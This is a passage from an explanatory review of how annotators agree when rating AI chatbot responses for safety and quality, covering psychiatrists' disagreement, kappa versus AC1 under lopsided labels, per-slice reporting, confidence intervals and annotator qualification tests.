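| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
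| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Every single-rater ICC is below 0.40, which is poor by the convention that Jafari and colleagues use. Psychiatrists sometimes disagree about real patients too. In field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

The pooled row again overstates how well the raters agree. Its ICC of 0.269 is higher than that of six of the eight factors, which average 0.21, and its alpha is 0.147, compared with an average of 0.03. As in the weapons and cooking example, pooling counts differences between the slices as agreement between raters. Here the slices differ because some factors get higher scores than others.

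Alpha is negative for boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. The raters may have ranked the responses in opposite orders, but a constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. The two scores for each response always differ, but two scores drawn at random from the pool differ only half of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, though neither rater has ranked any response above another. The psychiatrists' scores look like a milder version of this. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A had scored 4. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the raters' orderings agree a little more than they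 conflict once the differences in strictness are removed.

The raters differed in strictness on other factors too. Rater A averaged 4.19 over all eight factors, Rater B 3.76 and Rater C 3.64. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

### What the interviews add

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally let it pass if not. Expert B asked whether it would get the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it drove the person away. Expert C thought about how people from different cultures and circumstances might take the same words.

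The experts also explained how they scored boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are two defensible views of what an AI should do, and that better instructions wouldn't remove the difference.

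The psychiatrists do seem to hold different views, but part of their disagreement may still come from the rubric. Whether a response says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help are both matters of fact. If the psychiatrists had marked the two separately, they would probably have agreed on most responses. They would still have disagreed about which of the two a good response must do, and that kind of disagreement should be treated differently from a mistake.

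The interviews are limited evidence. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of a safety-first outlook from the personal leniency of the psychiatrist who held it. The psychiatrists also explained their scores only after giving them. They rated each response once, so the study didn't measure how far each would have agreed with their own scores a month later. If that self-agreement were also low, much of the disagreement between the psychiatrists would be inconsistency.

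### Where the psychiatrists disagreed most

To compare kinds of risk, Jafari and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their centre in points on the scale. If the centre is the mean of the three ratings, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.67.

| Kind of risk | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
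| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encouraging avoidance (anxiety) | 0.492 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforcing obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Reinforcing a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punishing ADHD-related behaviour | 0.461 |

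According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the widest disagreement. In the table, hallucinations rank higher, but by only 0.004, which is too little to be meaningful. The psychiatrists agreed most on ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256, p = 0.022). However, ten kinds of risk allow 45 such comparisons, and this one compares the second-highest value with the lowest. Unless the researchers chose it in advance, the p-value overstates the evidence. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because the four kinds of risk that involve suicide, self-harm or psychosis all lie between 0.564 and 0.602, while the other six lie between 0.461 and 0.495.

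Disagreement did not rise steadily with clinical severity. It was highest for high-severity messages, at 0.552, followed by low-severity messages at 0.512 and moderate ones at 0.497. The highest value for any combination of condition and severity was 0.649, for severe depression. The study therefore supports the claim that these psychiatrists disagreed more about acute crises, but not a general rule that disagreement rises with risk.

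### Three raters and a narrow range

One objection that could weaken the study's main result is that it used only three raters. The confidence interval for the pooled ICC is narrow (0.245 to 0.293), and Jafari and colleagues call the estimate stable, but the interval can only describe what would happen if the same three people rated other responses. With three other psychiatrists, the ICC could be much higher or lower. Rater C alone accounts for much of the trouble with boundaries. The researchers also picked the three for their different specialties and outlooks, so the study is a good test of whether experts can disagree this much but doesn't reliably estimate how much they usually do. The researchers call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

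The other objection is that an ICC falls when the items are alike, even if the raters are as careful as before. Suppose the annotator and residual variances total 0.5. If the item variance is also 0.5, the ICC is 0.50. If the responses are similar in quality, so the item variance is only 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.17. Modern chatbots rarely encourage suicide outright, so the range of quality on the harm factors may have been narrow.

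The low ICCs for severity and likelihood of harm are probably due in part to the narrow range of scores. Rater C's mean was 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood on a scale that ends at 5, so at least 73% and 78% of those scores, respectively, must have been 5s. That left little variation for other raters' scores to match. The mean absolute deviation on these two factors was also no higher than about 0.55 for any of the four models, which is not unusual for this study. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later interpret a high score on these two as more harm. The scores are bunched at one end under either interpretation, but it is unclear whether Rater C thought the responses were very safe or very harmful.

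A lack of variety in the responses cannot explain the gap between raters on Boundaries, because they read the same text. GPT-5's responses had a deviation of 0.92 on this factor, the largest for any model and factor, and Rater A's average was 1.69 points above Rater C's. A panel could test the objection about variety directly by rating some deliberately harmful responses along with the ordinary ones. If the ICC for harm rose sharply, the three psychiatrists could at least agree on which answers are dangerous, which is the judgement a safety filter depends on most.

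### Other evidence on harm

Other safety datasets don't show a consistent link between risk and agreement either. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.632 on how harmful a prompt was, but only 0.43 to 0.56 on measures of severity. By category of harm, agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for pity (a kappa of 0.09) and erasure (0.18). Physical harm is a serious risk, so high agreement on it is the opposite of what the results for the psychiatrists might suggest, but a threat to someone's body is easier to recognise than a tone of pity. Erasure was also among the categories rated most harmful, with a mean of 4.55 for its ten prompts, so agreement was high for some severe categories and low for others.

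The four annotators also differed in strictness, with median harm ratings from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.99). A team could rely on these ratings to learn which kinds of harm are worst, but if it removed everything rated 4 or above, it would get very different results depending on whose ratings it used.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports agreement on 225 prompts, each rated by at least two annotators on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. When the researchers reduced the scale to two labels, kappa was 0.55. They report that annotators who disagreed usually differed by one step rather than across the line between safe and harmful, but one step in the middle of the scale also crosses that line. A kappa of 0.55 on two labels still leaves many annotator pairs split across it, about 22% if the two labels were equally common.

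The researchers had also chosen the prompts from cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, so they expected disagreement. Many projects collect their high-risk items in a similar way, because a random sample of conversations contains few dangerous ones. Low agreement on these items then reflects how the project selected them as well as how risky they are.

In two of three translation datasets, annotators agreed more on major errors, which can mislead a reader, than on minor ones, which spoil the style. Almaghout and colleagues measured how far two annotators marked the same passages as errors of the same severity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones in data from 2023, and 0.32 and 0.23 in the WMT25 data. In their own web-page data, agreement was lower for major errors (0.20) than for minor ones (0.27).

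### Who the annotators are

Agreement also depends on which annotators a project pairs. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a dataset of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in 2023. According to Jafari and colleagues, its raters disagreed substantially, and demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement. Similarly, each annotator in DisaBench gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability.

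Suppose people in one group call a certain kind of response harmful 90% of the time and people in another group do so 40% of the time. If they judge independently, two people from the first group agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of these responses, and two from the second group agree on 52%. A person from the first group and a person from the second agree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%. With the same items and guidelines, a project that hires only from the first group will report 82% agreement, and one that draws its annotators equally from both will report about 55%. The higher figure does not measure how the second group would label the responses.

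This matters particularly for language slices, because a project's Yoruba annotators will usually differ from its English ones in more than language. They may live in another country, have a different education or belong to a different generation, and any of these could explain a difference in agreement between the two slices.

### What the figures allow one to compare

The studies measured different things on different scales, and the table shows how little they have in common.

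| Study | Task | People per item | Measure | Range over slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imamovic and colleagues | Evaluative sentences in talks, 11 domains | 2 | Kappa | Low to above 0.50 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Scores for translations, 14 language pairs | 2 or more | Alpha | Very low to above 0.90 |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Harmful or not, 3 languages and 6 models | 2 | Kappa | 0.66 to 0.98 |
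| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety, 10 kinds of risk | 3 | Mean absolute deviation | 0.46 to 0.60 points |
| *DisaBench* | Harms to disabled people, by category | 4 for the prompt ratings | Kappa | From 0.09 up |

The Yoruba speakers' 0.66 and the psychiatrists' 0.295 come from tasks and statistics too different to show which group is more reliable. The Yoruba speakers chose between two labels and the psychiatrists among five, kappa and ICC treat chance and strictness differently, and many of the Yoruba responses were gibberish. The verbal grades don't make the scores comparable, because the researchers took them from different conventions. Anyanwu and colleagues ask for a kappa of 0.60, Almaghout and colleagues for an alpha of 0.667, and Jafari and colleagues call an ICC of 0.40 fair.

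Even within a study, a ranking can depend on the coefficient, as it did for the models in *FFE-Hallu*. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, compared a model judge with two human annotators. The judge agreed with the first annotator on 86.8% of the items and with the second on 80.0%, but kappa was lower with the first (0.327) than with the second (0.387). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports harm ratings with low alpha but high AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales. Lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out, so a difference between domains, languages or risk levels is more convincing if it appears in both observed agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient.

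Agreement on two parts of a study's data can be compared if it was measured the same way and the same people labelled both parts. The psychiatrists rated all ten kinds of risk, so a change of raters can't explain why they disagreed more widely on suicide than on ADHD. The TED talk and translation studies used different people for different parts, so their results show that agreement varied but not why. Bilingual annotators would allow languages to be compared using the same people. For example, two people who speak both Yoruba and English could label responses to the same requests in both languages. If they also judged only responses that made sense, any remaining gap in agreement would be better evidence about the effect of the language itself.

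## How should agreement be calculated and reported for each slice?

The formulas for a slice are the same as for a whole collection. Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, or how common each label is within a slice, which makes slice figures hard to compare. Suppose two annotators label 100 general questions and 100 questions about drug doses as harmful or safe, and agree on 94 in each slice.

| | General | Drug doses |
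|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 2 | 47 |
| Both safe | 92 | 47 |
| Split, three each way | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Expected agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In the general slice, each annotator marks 5% of the items as harmful, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the items. With an observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. In the drug-dose slice, both labels are equally common, so the expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.88. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this effect a paradox in 1990 because agreement can be high while kappa is low.

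The paradox mostly disappears when agreement on the harmful label is calculated separately. Positive agreement is the chance that, if one annotator calls an item harmful, the other does too:

positive agreement = 2 × items both call harmful / all harmful labels from both annotators

Positive agreement is 4/10 = 0.40 for the general items and 94/100 = 0.94 for the drug-dose items. The 94% observed agreement on general questions comes almost entirely from safe items. When two annotators use a label equally often, kappa equals positive agreement corrected for how common the label is. For the general items, this gives (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.37.

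Kappa reflects the quality of a slice's labels better than the skill of its annotators, because it can fall when harmful items are rarer even if the annotators are just as careful. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, making their mistakes independently. If half of the items are harmful, they agree on 86% and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% are harmful, they agree on 90% but kappa is 0.41. The labels are worse in the second slice, where about 49% of the items an annotator flags are actually harmful, compared with 95% in the first.

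### Arguments about AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to address the paradox. AC1 uses the kappa formula but calculates expected agreement differently. With two labels, expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is one label's share of all the labels given. For the general items this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93. The general slice therefore ranks above the drug-dose slice on AC1 but far below it on kappa.

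Gwet's AC1 assumes that annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses. If 92 of 100 questions are about recipes and train times, two annotators who call them safe have probably read them and had no reason to guess. Kappa treats nearly all of that agreement as what chance would produce. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the expected agreement in AC1 can never exceed 0.5, however lopsided the labels are. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, compared the two coefficients on personality-disorder diagnoses for 67 patients because they considered kappa's statistical problems well documented.

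The objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when annotators share no judgement. Suppose two people never read the items and each mark a random 5% as harmful. They agree on 90.5% of the items, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.90. Or suppose both call 94 of 100 items safe and each marks a different 3 of the other 6 as harmful, so they never agree that an item is harmful. Kappa is then −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar scenario, in which all the agreement falls on one label, kappa is negative and AC1 stays very close to the observed agreement.

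For a high-risk slice, the second argument is stronger because the purpose is to learn whether annotators find the same dangerous items, and AC1 hardly changes when they don't. AC1 can still be useful next to kappa, since a large gap between the two suggests that one label dominates. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that the Landis and Koch labels don't suit AC1. Reporting kappa for the balanced slices and AC1 for the imbalanced ones would make the slices look more alike than they are.

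For two labels, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports that balancing the labels by hand in the ophthalmology example discussed earlier moved kappa very close to this adjusted value. The adjusted kappa is 0.88 for both the general and the drug-dose items, so it adds no information to the 94% observed agreement.

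It is safest to report the label shares, observed agreement, positive agreement on the label that matters most and a single chance-corrected coefficient, using the same coefficient for every slice. Positive agreement is hard to interpret without the label shares, because 0.94 would be unimpressive for a label that annotators give to 94% of items. Where there are more than two labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises calculating kappa for each label separately, because the overall kappa can hide a low value for one label. These calculations take little extra work. The R package irrCAC, for example, calculates percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 from the same table.

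### Lopsided labels in published data

*I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALQUE, a benchmark that tests whether language models prefer sentence patterns carried over from English. Native speakers said whether they preferred a natural sentence or an overly literal version, and how strongly. A second annotator labelled 50 pairs in each language. The annotators agreed on whether the natural version was better for 86% of the pairs in both Portuguese and Japanese, but kappa was 0.45 in Portuguese and 0.61 in Japanese, entirely because the labels' frequencies differed.

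An extra set of 50 Japanese pairs, with patterns from five other languages, has 70% agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. Nakai and colleagues explain that the first annotator had chosen material in which the natural version was always better. If one annotator gives all 50 pairs the same label, expected agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa would be 0 whatever the second annotator did. The zero is not evidence that the annotators were guessing. However, Nakai and colleagues also describe the agreement on this set as high, although 70% is the lowest figure in their table and the second annotator disagreed on 15 of the 50 pairs by not preferring the natural version. The same labels would give an AC1 of 0.60 and an alpha of −0.16, so a reader who saw only one of these numbers would have little idea of how the annotators had labelled the pairs.

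In a second case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) may have been too quick to blame the paradox. *TS-Skill* used language models to write questions and answers about time series, such as server loads or stock prices. Ten reviewers checked samples from three model set-ups, with 6 to 10 reviewers for each item. The table shows their judgements of the questions. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of reviewer pairs.

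| Model set-up | Items with at least 80% "accept" votes | Alpha | Share of "reject" votes | Positive agreement on "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-VL | 87.9% | 0.246 | 6.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 90.9% | 0.107 | 4.8% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.1% | −0.011 | 4.4% | 0.06 |

Alpha falls as the consensus rises. Wang and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, rely mainly on the consensus figures and write that the near-zero alpha shouldn't be read as low agreement. The reviewers did accept almost everything, but they hardly agreed on which questions were bad. If one reviewer rejected a GPT-5.4 question, another reviewer rejected it only 6% of the time, barely more than the 4.4% expected by chance. The consensus measure counts only "accept" votes, so a question that every reviewer rejected would lower it. It therefore measures how good the questions were more than how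 consistently people judged them. Alpha would be the better guide for anyone using the votes to remove bad questions.

The same reviewers did better on the answers. On GPT-5.4's answers, their raw agreement was lower than on the questions (86.1% against 91.7%), but alpha was higher, at 0.375, and so was positive agreement on "reject", at 0.39.

Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan (2024), in *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants*, found the effect between languages. They studied French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with few digital resources. Two native speakers of each language each rated 100 dictionary examples written by models, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether a sentence was typical, informative and intelligible. Alpha for the three criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 in Tetun but only from −0.05 to 0.38 in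 French. More than 95% of the French ratings were "yes", so alpha depended on whether the two raters gave their few other answers to the same sentences. Merx and colleagues suspect that agreement was higher in Tetun because its sentences contained more obvious mistakes, which would be the same explanation as for the Yoruba responses in the previous section.

In Indonesian, alpha for "informative" was −0.27, but only 77% of those ratings were "yes", so prevalence is a weaker explanation there. One of the two Indonesian annotators was stricter, with an average overall rating of 4.09 out of 5 against 4.73 for the other. Such a difference can push alpha below zero, as in the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries. Reporting each annotator's label shares would help readers tell this case from the French one.

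### How certain is a slice figure?

A bootstrap shows how much a figure depends on which items happened to be in the slice. A program draws 100 items at random from the slice's 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the drug-dose items above, the interval is about 0.78 to 0.96, so 100 items were plenty to measure kappa. The general slice needs far more than 100 items, because its interval is about −0.04 to 0.74. Only eight of its items have any harmful label, and about 13% of the resamples contain neither of the two that the annotators agreed were harmful.

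Like the psychiatrists' interval, this one covers new items but not new annotators. To cover both, the program must also draw annotators with repeats and ignore pairs that match an annotator with their own copy. Suppose six people all label the same 300 items in a slice. Five of them agree with each other 90% of the time, but the sixth agrees with each of the others only 70% of the time. The average over all 15 pairs is 83%. Resampling the items gives a margin of at most about 4 points. Resampling the annotators gives a range from about 74% to 90%, even with an unlimited number of items, depending on how often the sixth person is drawn. The wider interval applies if the project will later hire more people for this slice.

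Resampling annotators with replacement can't work with two annotators, because half of the draws would contain the same person twice, and it is very crude with three. A project with so few annotators can only report an interval that reflects the sampling of items, and state that the agreement figure applies only to those two or three people.

Software can also give a wrong confidence interval. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which SPSS and other packages have implemented, is invalid for confidence intervals, and he proposes a replacement. Bootstrapping the interval also avoids the old formula.

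To compare two slices, a project should calculate an interval for the difference between them, which is more reliable than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. If the same people labelled both slices, each resample should use the same draw of annotators in both, so that one lenient person affects both figures as they would in reality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design*, found that several large-sample tests for differences in AC1 may perform poorly when there are few items or AC1 is high, and they recommend exact methods in those cases. Safety data commonly meets both conditions. The result also depends on the coefficient, since the general and drug-dose slices differ by 0.05 in AC1 but by 0.51 in kappa.

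### Too many slices

Five domains, four languages and three levels of risk make 60 slices. If agreement were the same in all of them and a project compared each with the general average at the 5% level, it should expect about three false alarms. The chance of at least one would be roughly 95% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 60 reduces that chance to about 5%, but a slice then has to differ from the average by about 3.3 standard errors, instead of 2, to be flagged. This makes real differences easier to miss, which is a poor trade-off for slices that contain dangerous material such as instructions for overdoses.

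It makes more sense to choose a few main slices, such as those where low agreement would delay a release or lead to new guidelines, and correct for multiple comparisons only among those. The report can still include the other slices as exploratory results. If one of them shows low agreement, the project can double-label new items from it to see whether the result holds.

The project should also name its slices before anyone sees the agreement figures. Otherwise a team can merge Nepali with Hindi, or move an awkward subject from "medicine" to "general", until every slice passes. Even an honest team can do this, because there are always several reasonable ways to divide the data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends a form that researchers can mostly fill in before a study. The form covers the languages, how the researchers will select the outputs, who the evaluators are and the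 sample's statistical power. A project could easily add a list of its slices, with the coefficient and the lowest acceptable figure for each.

### Are slice figures too unstable to report?

Many papers don report agreement at all, let alone for each slice. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer texts generated by models. Of the papers with several annotators, 51% reported agreement, which was 46% of all the papers. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. These percentages are generous, because Mei and colleagues counted even brief mentions. But they note that an agreement figure may be unnecessary where annotators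 settle their differences by discussion.

The papers that reported agreement calculated it on a median of 190 items. A study needs about 200 items in each slice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% agreement in one and 80% in the other.

The main practical objection to slice figures is that they can be too unstable to interpret. The review's annotators answered 37 questions about each paper, but Mei and colleagues reported agreement only by type of question because they considered estimates for each question too unstable. They acknowledge that this hides differences in difficulty, and some questions were much harder than others. On the yes-or-no questions, three annotators matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51 (a model passage later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54).

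They had reason to pool the questions, because their agreement test covered only five papers and each annotator's score on any one question could only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. But a reader who wants to rely on the 51% needs to know how accurately the annotators recorded whether a paper reported agreement, and an average over 23 yes-or-no questions doesn't show that. Pooling may also have inflated the kappa, as it did for weapons and cooking, because nearly every paper named the qualities it evaluated and no paper used a power analysis. The 115 pooled answers also come from only five papers, which makes them much less informative than 115 answers from different papers.

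Reporting an interval with each agreement figure lets readers see which figures are unstable. "Four of five, interval 28% to 99%" is awkward to print, but readers can see from it that the project hasn't measured agreement on that question. A stable figure requires more labels, which the review nearly had. One of its lead authors checked 105 papers that other annotators had coded. If that person had coded them again without seeing the first answers, each question would have had its own agreement figure with a margin of about 7 points.

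When more labels aren't available, partial pooling offers a compromise between a noisy slice figure and an average that ignores the slice:

estimate = w × slice figure + (1 − w) × average of all slices

w = variance between slices / (variance between slices + sampling variance of this slice)

Suppose agreement averages 85% over all slices, with a true standard deviation of 5 points between them, and a slice with 40 items has 70% agreement. The slice's sampling variance is 0.7 × 0.3 / 40 = 0.00525 and the variance between slices is 0.05² = 0.0025, so w, the weight on the slice's own agreement, is 0.32 and the estimate for the slice is 80%. With 400 items and the same 70% agreement, w rises to 0.83 and the estimate is 73%.

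Partial pooling reduces the average error over many slices, but it can be a bad choice for the slice that matters most. The formula assumes that only their agreement figures distinguish the slices, while a project often has good reason to expect more disagreement on high-risk items. Raising the high-risk figure from 70% to 80% because annotators agree about recipes would be a mistake. Partial pooling is safer among slices of similar risk, and reports should always show the unadjusted figure next to the estimate.

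### A sample table

The table shows an example report for an invented project in which two people label each item as harmful or safe. The project named the four slices in advance. The intervals are approximate and apply to other items judged by the same annotators. "Adjudicated" is the share of items that went through a procedure for settling disagreements.

| Slice | Items | Annotators | Labels "harmful" | Observed agreement | Positive agreement | Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) | Adjudicated |
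|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, general, low risk | 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 96% | 0.50 | 0.48 (0.34–0.62) | 4% |
| English, medical, high risk | 300 | 4 | 33% | 88% | 0.82 | 0.73 (0.65–0.81) | 12% |
| Nepali, general, low risk | 200 | 3 | 5% | 94% | 0.40 | 0.37 (0.09–0.65) | 6% |
| Nepali, medical, high risk | 60 | 2 | 33% | 75% | 0.62 | 0.43 (0.19–0.67) | 10% |
| All items | 1,560 | 21 | 11% | 93% | 0.69 | 0.66 (0.60–0.72) | 6% |

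Three of the four slices have a kappa below 0.50. Reporting only the bottom row would hide this, because it shows 93% agreement and a kappa that Landis and Koch would call "substantial". In the English general slice, which has the highest observed agreement of the four, a second annotator confirms only half of the harmful labels. That may be acceptable for low-risk questions, but it would be a weak basis for training a safety classifier.

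The two medical slices have the same share of harmful labels, so prevalence can't explain the 0.30 difference in kappa between them (interval about 0.04 to 0.56). Language may not be the cause either, because different people labelled the two slices. The last column shows that the project adjudicated only 10% of the Nepali medical items, although the annotators split on 25%, which leaves 9 of the 60 items without a final label.

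Researchers can record much of the other information a reader needs in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard template for describing how they ran an evaluation with human judges. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised it in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many experiments, mainly so that different researchers would fill it in more consistently. *Preregistering NLP Research* selects 20 questions from the first version. These cover most of the information behind the first three columns, including the languages, the selection of outputs, and the annotators' training and background. They also cover quality checks and statistical power, but not label shares or agreement in each language or domain.

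The datasheet describes a single experiment, while the table has a row for each slice, so a project may need more than one datasheet. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) says that researchers should suspect they have more than one experiment if they want to answer that they did one thing in one part and something else in another. If physicians labelled the medical items under their own guidelines and general annotators labelled the rest, the invented project would need a separate datasheet for the medical slices. Each row of the table could then link to the datasheet that applies to it.

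## How do qualification tasks establish who may label what?

The agreement figure for a slice reflects who labelled it, so a project has to decide who may label which slice before collecting any labels. It can use three kinds of evidence. The first is credentials, including degrees, licences and publications. The second is general screening of an annotator's record or profile, which can include the share of earlier jobs that clients approved. The third is a qualification task, in which the annotator labels items like those in the slice and the project compares the answers with a key.

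### Credentials and general screening

*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the code of language-modelling research, chose its 30 specialists by their credentials. Each met at least two of three conditions: a PhD or several peer-reviewed publications, two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and experience as a reviewer or a comparable research record. The specialists worked on papers from their own field, so the credentials were relevant. But a publication record doesn't show how carefully someone checks code, and the three certified psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses disagreed widely despite sharing a qualification.

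General screening is even weaker evidence that someone can label a particular slice. A 95% approval rate shows that earlier clients rarely rejected someone's work, but that work may have been unrelated, such as typing up receipts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) therefore required crowd workers to pass an English test that mirrored the annotation work, in addition to having a 90% approval rate and 500 accepted tasks.

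Self-declared expertise didn't make crowd workers more accurate in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026). Annotators decided whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Crowd workers who listed "English language" among their skills were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Seven linguistics students reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. With so few students, their lead over the crowd wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). Hartmann suspects that the recruitment platform didn't make clear that its "English language" category meant linguistics.

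Published descriptions often don't distinguish between these kinds of evidence. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers report on their annotators, records the same "yes" for a qualification test as for a minimum approval rate. It also counts annotators as native speakers if their reported ethnicity matches the language. These rules may be reasonable for a survey, but a project that used them to choose annotators would learn little about whether those people can label its items.

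### Building the test

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, gave annotators a separate test for each subject, with ten items from a pool that the benchmark didn't use. Undergraduates who would check the students' questions had to tell five sound questions from five with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. Crowd workers saw ten conversations between a student and a tutor, each with a proposed category of risk, and had to confirm or reject the category. Of 33 crowd workers, 24 passed, eight in each subject. The project needed eight per subject, so recruitment probably stopped once that many had passed.

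The test covers subjects better than risks. It has only ten items for eleven categories of risk, so a worker could qualify without seeing an example of every category. A project that wants figures for high-risk slices has to draw test items from those slices, including the difficult cases.

The answer key for a qualification test needs more than one expert. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts judged 101 texts on which a model's labels differed from the dataset's own. The first two experts had a kappa of 0.44 with each other, but only 0.16 and 0.11 with the third, who rejected both labels in 45% of cases. If the third expert had written a test from these texts, the other two might have failed it. Agreement may be higher on ordinary texts, since these were chosen because their labels conflicted.

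Suppose one expert writes the answer key for a qualification test and gets 90% of the answers right. An annotator who makes no mistakes then matches the key on 90% of the items, and fails a ten-item test with a pass mark of 8 about 7% of the time. Now suppose three such experts answer each item independently, and the project keeps only the items on which all three agree. If each item has two possible labels, the project keeps 73% of the items, and about 1 in 730 of the kept answers is wrong. Experts who trained together may share mistakes, which would make the error rate higher.

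The test should also ask for reasons. An annotator who rejects the longer ibuprofen response for its length gives the same label as one who noticed a wrong dose, but only the second should label medical items. Reasons can also expose faults in the test. Hartmann required a comment on each of the first ten items and found that the comments on low-agreement items revealed inconsistencies in the study's categories.

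A test of background knowledge is easier to mark, but it doesn't measure labelling skill. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) asked people to judge videos that explain research papers. For each of the twenty papers, an annotator first had to answer seven of ten background questions correctly. This excludes people who can't follow the video, but someone who knows the subject may still be a poor judge of how clearly it is taught.

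### What a pass mark lets through

If an annotator labels each test item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least m of n items right is:

probability of passing = sum over k from m to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the annotator gets right. The table compares an annotator who is right 70% of the time with one who is right 90% of the time.

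| Test | 70% accuracy: passes | 90% accuracy: passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 items | 53% | 92% |
| 8 of 10 items | 38% | 93% |
| 9 of 10 items | 15% | 74% |
| 8 of 10 items, with one retest | 62% | Over 99% |
| 24 of 30 items | 16% | 97% |

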